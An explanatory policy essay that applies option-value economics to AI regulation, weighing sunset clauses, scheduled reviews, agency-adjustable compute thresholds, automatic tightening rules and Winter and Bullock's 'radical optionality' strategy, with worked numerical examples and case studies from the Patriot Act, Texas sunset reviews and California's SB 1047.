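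The risk of concentrating power is a good reason to value some large changes less, but it does not make the present course safe. The winner of a race to superintelligence could gain far more power than an inspectorate would have, and would face fewer legal limits. Large changes also differ in how much they concentrate power. An agency that can forbid a training run is less dangerous than a national project that builds the most powerful AI for one government. A ban that covers governments as well as companies keeps the technology from everyone, though someone must still decide who has broken the rules.

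How long a bad result would last matters as much as how bad it is. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that some events this century could affect how well the world goes for an extremely long time. The effects of most past choices have faded, and institutions have usually changed because leaders died, successors disagreed, or rivals overtook them. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could weaken these sources of change. For example, a regime could give AI systems a fixed constitution to enforce and keep copies of them, so that the enforcers never aged and their goals never changed.

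Suppose the backlash in the first example does 5 units of harm a year, and people have a 10 percent chance each year of ending it. It then lasts ten years on average, which gives the earlier F of −50 and a threshold of 53 percent. If the yearly chance were only 1 percent, the backlash would last a hundred years on average, F would be −500, and the attempt would need an 88 percent chance of success. If instead F stayed at −50 but the benefits of success lasted ten times as long, G would be 1,000 and an 8 percent chance of success would be enough. If every outcome lasted ten times as long, the stakes would be ten times as high, but the threshold would still be 53 percent.

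Persistence therefore changes the decision mainly when one outcome is harder to leave than the others. Human extinction is permanent, and a world government with incorruptible AI enforcers could be nearly permanent, while Congress can repeal an ordinary AI law whenever it has the votes. The strongest argument for a ban on superintelligence is that it postpones a choice people might never be able to reverse. But this argument holds only if people can replace whoever enforces the ban.

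## How to make a step easier to revise

When legislators write a law, they partly decide how hard it will be to replace. They can give it an expiry date or let an agency change its thresholds. Such clauses keep a later choice open, and economists have worked out the value of keeping choices open.

### What an open choice is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development when its future benefits are uncertain. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows what the crops would be worth, but it doesn't know whether the forest contains very valuable genetic information or almost none. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government waits, it can learn more and still clear the forest later. A study that treats today's decision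 as final therefore undervalues leaving the forest alone. Economists call the missing amount *option value*, or quasi-option value.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for it. With two choices, keep and drop, the option value is

E[max(keep, drop)] − max(E[keep], E[drop]),

where E means the expected value. The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning the truth, and the second is what they can expect if they must choose now. The difference is never negative, because people who learn more can always stick with their original choice. But it is zero if no information arrives, or if nobody can still change the decision when it does.

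Suppose a new AI rule has a 60 percent chance of being right. It gains 10 a period if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, and everyone learns which after the first of two periods. The expected gain is 6 − 4, or 2 a period, so a permanent rule is worth 4. If the rule expires after the first period, the legislature can renew it if it is right and let it lapse if it is wrong. The second period is then worth 6 instead of 2, so the option value of being able to drop the rule is 4. If the extra review and vote reduce the total by 1, the expiring rule is worth 2 + 6 − 1, or 7.

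Legislatures don't always renew good rules, though. If a good rule lapses with probability k, the expiring version is worth 7 − 6k, so it is worth less than the permanent rule once k exceeds one half. A legislature can also renew a bad rule out of habit.

| Choice today | What happens later | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | It stays, right or wrong | 4 |
| Expiring rule | The legislature renews it only if it is right | 7 |
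| Expiring rule | The legislature always renews it | 3 |
| Expiring rule | The legislature never renews it | 1 |
| No rule yet | The truth comes out anyway, and the legislature passes the rule if it is right | 6 |
| No rule yet | Nobody learns anything, and the legislature passes the rule in the second period | 2 |

The example assumes that nobody can repeal a permanent rule. If the legislature had an even chance of repealing a wrong one, the permanent rule would be worth 6, and expiry would be better only if k were below one sixth. Expiry dates therefore look most useful where repeal is hardest, as in the US Congress. But a renewal needs the same votes as a repeal, so a Congress that cannot repeal a bad law may also fail to renew a good one.

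### How sunset clauses have performed

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The best-known examples are in anti-terrorism laws. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) cites an international study by John Finn, which found that these laws hardly ever expire. The paper also describes the USA Patriot Act of 2001, which had 16 sections due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the act several times after very little evaluation. It made 14 of the sections permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed only in 2020.

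In Israel, by contrast, most of the temporary laws that Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) studied in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* did expire. Temporary laws rose from about 3 percent of new laws in the first parliament to 15 percent in the nineteenth. But his findings cast doubt on the common idea that legislatures use temporary laws as experiments. A law that expires before anyone has studied its effects has no option value, because legislators know no more than they did when they passed it.

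Whether a law survives its expiry date probably depends a good deal on who wants to keep it. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) looked at nine countries and the European Union and concluded that these clauses had done little to reduce the burden of regulation. Expiry dates are meant to force a rule's supporters to justify it, but in practice they mobilise the agencies, politicians and interest groups that wanted the rule, while the officials who would like to remove it have no allies of similar strength.

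An AI safety law could have the opposite problem. Its strongest opponents would be companies with a lot at stake, while many of its supporters would be members of the public who had stopped paying attention. But federal preemption would have powerful defenders when it came up for renewal. Legislators who want to keep their options open should therefore be more willing to put an expiry date on preemption than on the safety duties. The June House draft, for example, limited preemption to three years.

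Sunset clauses seem to work better when someone has the staff and the duty to review the law. Texas has a commission that reviews state agencies before they expire, normally every 12 years. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), one recent round produced 100 proposed statutory changes and an estimated $135 million in net savings over five years. The Center puts the savings since 1985 at $17 for every dollar spent on the process. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Jones and Quandt's summary of research on American states, also finds the most consistent gains from sunsets on agencies. The gains vary in size from state to state, and expiration dates are only symbolic when renewal becomes automatic.

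These savings are little evidence of safety. An AI regulator's main benefit would be the accidents it prevents, which are much harder to count than its budget. Wegrich and colleagues found that a review's criteria affect which side wins, because a focus on costs helps a rule's opponents and a focus on its goals helps its supporters. An AI law with an expiry date should therefore specify in advance what reviewers must measure, such as how many serious incidents inspectors found before the company reported them.

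Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, cite earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are also more likely to become law. Opponents will accept more if they expect another chance to object, but the promise to let a law expire is sometimes insincere. The American tax cuts of 2001 were due to end in 2010, partly to get around budget rules, but their Republican backers began trying to make them permanent almost at once. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, argue that legislators should not make a law temporary merely to overcome opposition.

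### Scheduled reviews

A review clause requires someone to evaluate a law but leaves it in force, so a good rule cannot lapse by accident. But nobody has to act on the findings. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020, which Parliament passed in about four days, had a two-year expiry date and a vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. In a foreword to the report by Molloy and colleagues, Philip Norton, a member of the House of Lords, warns that debates on renewing laws may be short and poorly attended. He adds that the promise of a later review can make legislators less careful the first time.

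Molloy and colleagues want legislatures to set out, when they pass a law, how its review will work. They suggest, among other things, an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on how institutions learn about AI, sets a higher standard. Evidence of a problem must reach someone with the power to change things, and that person must give a reasoned answer that others can examine. California's yearly review of its AI definitions does not guarantee this, because the legislature can ignore it.

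### Thresholds that an agency can update

An agency can usually change a number faster than a legislature can. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) illustrates this with California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed the bill, DeepSeek released its reasoning model, built on V3, whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed to pass another one to fix its definition of covered models.

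An earlier version of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed cost threshold to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them. Passing a bill can therefore require a more rigid definition, so a flexible one is harder to enact than it seems.

An agency that can tighten a threshold can usually loosen it too. A reader replying to an article by Bullock (2026) pointed to a Supreme Court ruling in June that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader feared that the commission, which polices much of the technology industry, would struggle to build independent expertise. Congress could limit the damage by letting an agency lower a threshold on its own but requiring a vote to raise it, though overly strict thresholds would then be harder to correct.

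Updating a number also does not help if the law measures the wrong thing. The EU's AI Office has wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, but the AI Act requires it to focus on models instead of the companies that make them. As a result, a company that modifies an existing model often cannot tell whether the result counts as a new model that carries its own legal duties.

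### National minimums

A national law can set a minimum and let states go further. If the minimum is too weak, a single state can improve on it without waiting for Congress, which passed only 27 bills into law in 2023. Winter and Bullock conclude from that figure that Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad preemption law or to follow it soon with substantial rules. They still want federal law to take over eventually, in the small steps that Bullock favoured. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens until Congress acts.

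This arrangement fails if the states do nothing, or if they all copy the first law that passes, as they did with the 10^26 threshold. Winter and Bullock think most state governments lack the staff to protect and use confidential reports about dangerous capabilities, so they would have the federal government handle them.

### Automatic tightening

Some laws become stricter without another vote. A legislature might require audits now and, in the same law, require developers to get permission before releasing any model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Winter and Bullock call such rules if-then commitments. They go further than the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which let governments tighten limits quickly but only if they agree each time. When a rule tightens automatically, opponents need the votes to stop the change, whereas a rule with an expiry date lapses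 unless its supporters can renew it.

Opponents often manage to delay or repeal rules that tighten automatically. In 1997 Congress passed a formula that would cut the fees Medicare paid to doctors if spending grew too quickly. When the formula began to require large cuts, Congress postponed them year after year and finally repealed it in 2015. The European Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties is a milder example. Automatic tightening is most likely to survive if the affected companies have had time to prepare, or if some of them would gain from the stricter rule.

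The law's trigger can fail too. Anthropic's models came close to the company's danger thresholds without clearly crossing them, so a law that required proof of danger might never take effect. It would be safer for the law to apply whenever a developer cannot show that the danger is absent. OpenAI used roughly this standard when it slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability. This standard will sometimes stop a harmless model, but it is less likely to miss a dangerous one.

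### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock build a whole strategy around keeping choices open. Their essay, published in April 2026, starts from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
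- Governments need years to build the ability to provide it.

They conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now, including licences that require proof of safety, and prepare to regulate well later. The proposal is "radical" because they would spend almost unlimited money and effort on this preparation. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving such a huge transition would justify the cost.

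Most of the preparation is collecting information and hiring people. Developers would report confidentially to a federal agency, outside auditors would check their work, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Governments would also test models themselves, set security standards for model weights, and perhaps keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies. The burden on companies could be light. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

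Their case for waiting rests on governments' poor record of predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a similar argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Although he thinks superintelligence is 80 to 90 percent likely within 20 years, he considers most current proposals premature because heavy rules could lock in poor outcomes.

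Winter and Bullock tell people who want stricter rules to support these measures, since a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of passing soon. Bullock repeated in July that such people would find the strategy inadequate but should still prefer it to the status quo. By the break-even condition, this advice is right unless the measures lower the chance of a stricter law. That could happen if politicians cited a well-funded testing institute as evidence that the problem was already being handled.

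### Experts without the power to act

Britain already has much of what the strategy recommends. Its AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but Britain has no law on frontier AI. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that superintelligence was already effectively banned, because Britain lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. Neither would protect Britain from a system built elsewhere. The institute's expertise may still lead to a law, but the government has not yet used it to make one.

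*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models when companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every series of decisions is a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what can be lost in the meantime, and a real decision to make at that point. A testing institute that finds a dangerous model but cannot stop its release lacks the right to act. If it has to ask the legislature for a new law, the value of the government's option depends on how likely that law is to pass.

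Most of the powers that Winter and Bullock recommend help a government find things out, and few would let it stop a developer. They left out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be using powers meant for use against foreign enemies or in wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The risk of abuse is a serious reason for caution, but the authority needed to make the option real is also the most dangerous part of the design. If-then rules are a reasonable compromise, because legislators can write the conditions before they know which company will meet them.

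### When waiting is better

The strategy also assumes that governments will still be able to act after they have learned enough. In Callander's race, the industry may be too strong by then. For a similar reason, Herrera wants governments to steer how companies build AI infrastructure as well as how people use AI. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments wait for unmistakable evidence before building capacity, the time for a proportionate response will probably have passed. Critics can make the same argument against waiting to pass rules.

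In the two-period example, let m be the chance that a good rule can still pass in the second period. If the truth comes out anyway, waiting is worth 6m, so it beats a permanent rule only if m is above two thirds. A stronger industry would also find it easier to block the renewal of a good rule, so k would rise as m fell.

| Industry's later power | Wait (6m) | Expiring rule (7 − 6k) | Permanent rule |
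|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (m = 0.9, k = 0.1) | 5.4 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Strong (m = 0.4, k = 0.6) | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4 |

An expiring rule is best if the industry stays weak, but a permanent rule is best if the industry becomes strong, even though that rule might be wrong. People who believe in Callander's race should therefore be suspicious of sunset clauses on safety rules as well as of waiting.

Irreversible harm changes the result further. The OECD chapter describes two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy, because a country can waste money on unnecessary cuts but can also cause permanent warming by delaying necessary ones. Suppose that if the AI rule is right, going without it for the first period brings a 20 percent chance of a disaster with a loss of 50. The expected extra loss is 0.6 × 0.2 × 50, or 6, which cancels the entire value of waiting even if a later law is certain to pass. Option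 value then favours acting early, because the disaster would close off later choices.

Waiting also has to produce information. Governments can learn about AI capabilities from tests and reports without restricting anyone, but they learn less about how well a licence works until an agency has tried to issue one. Winter and Bullock's strategy is therefore stronger when governments are mainly unsure what AI will do than when they are mainly unsure which rules would work.

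Some people think governments have already learned enough to act. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, revealed a danger that rules on released products would miss, because the models involved were still in development. They want policymakers to oversee scientifically based safety procedures for AI research. In April, Winter and Bullock had acknowledged that preparation might at some point no longer be enough, but they did not say how anyone would recognise that point. Bullock praised the FRONTIER Act in July, so he, at least, was ready to support some binding rules by then.
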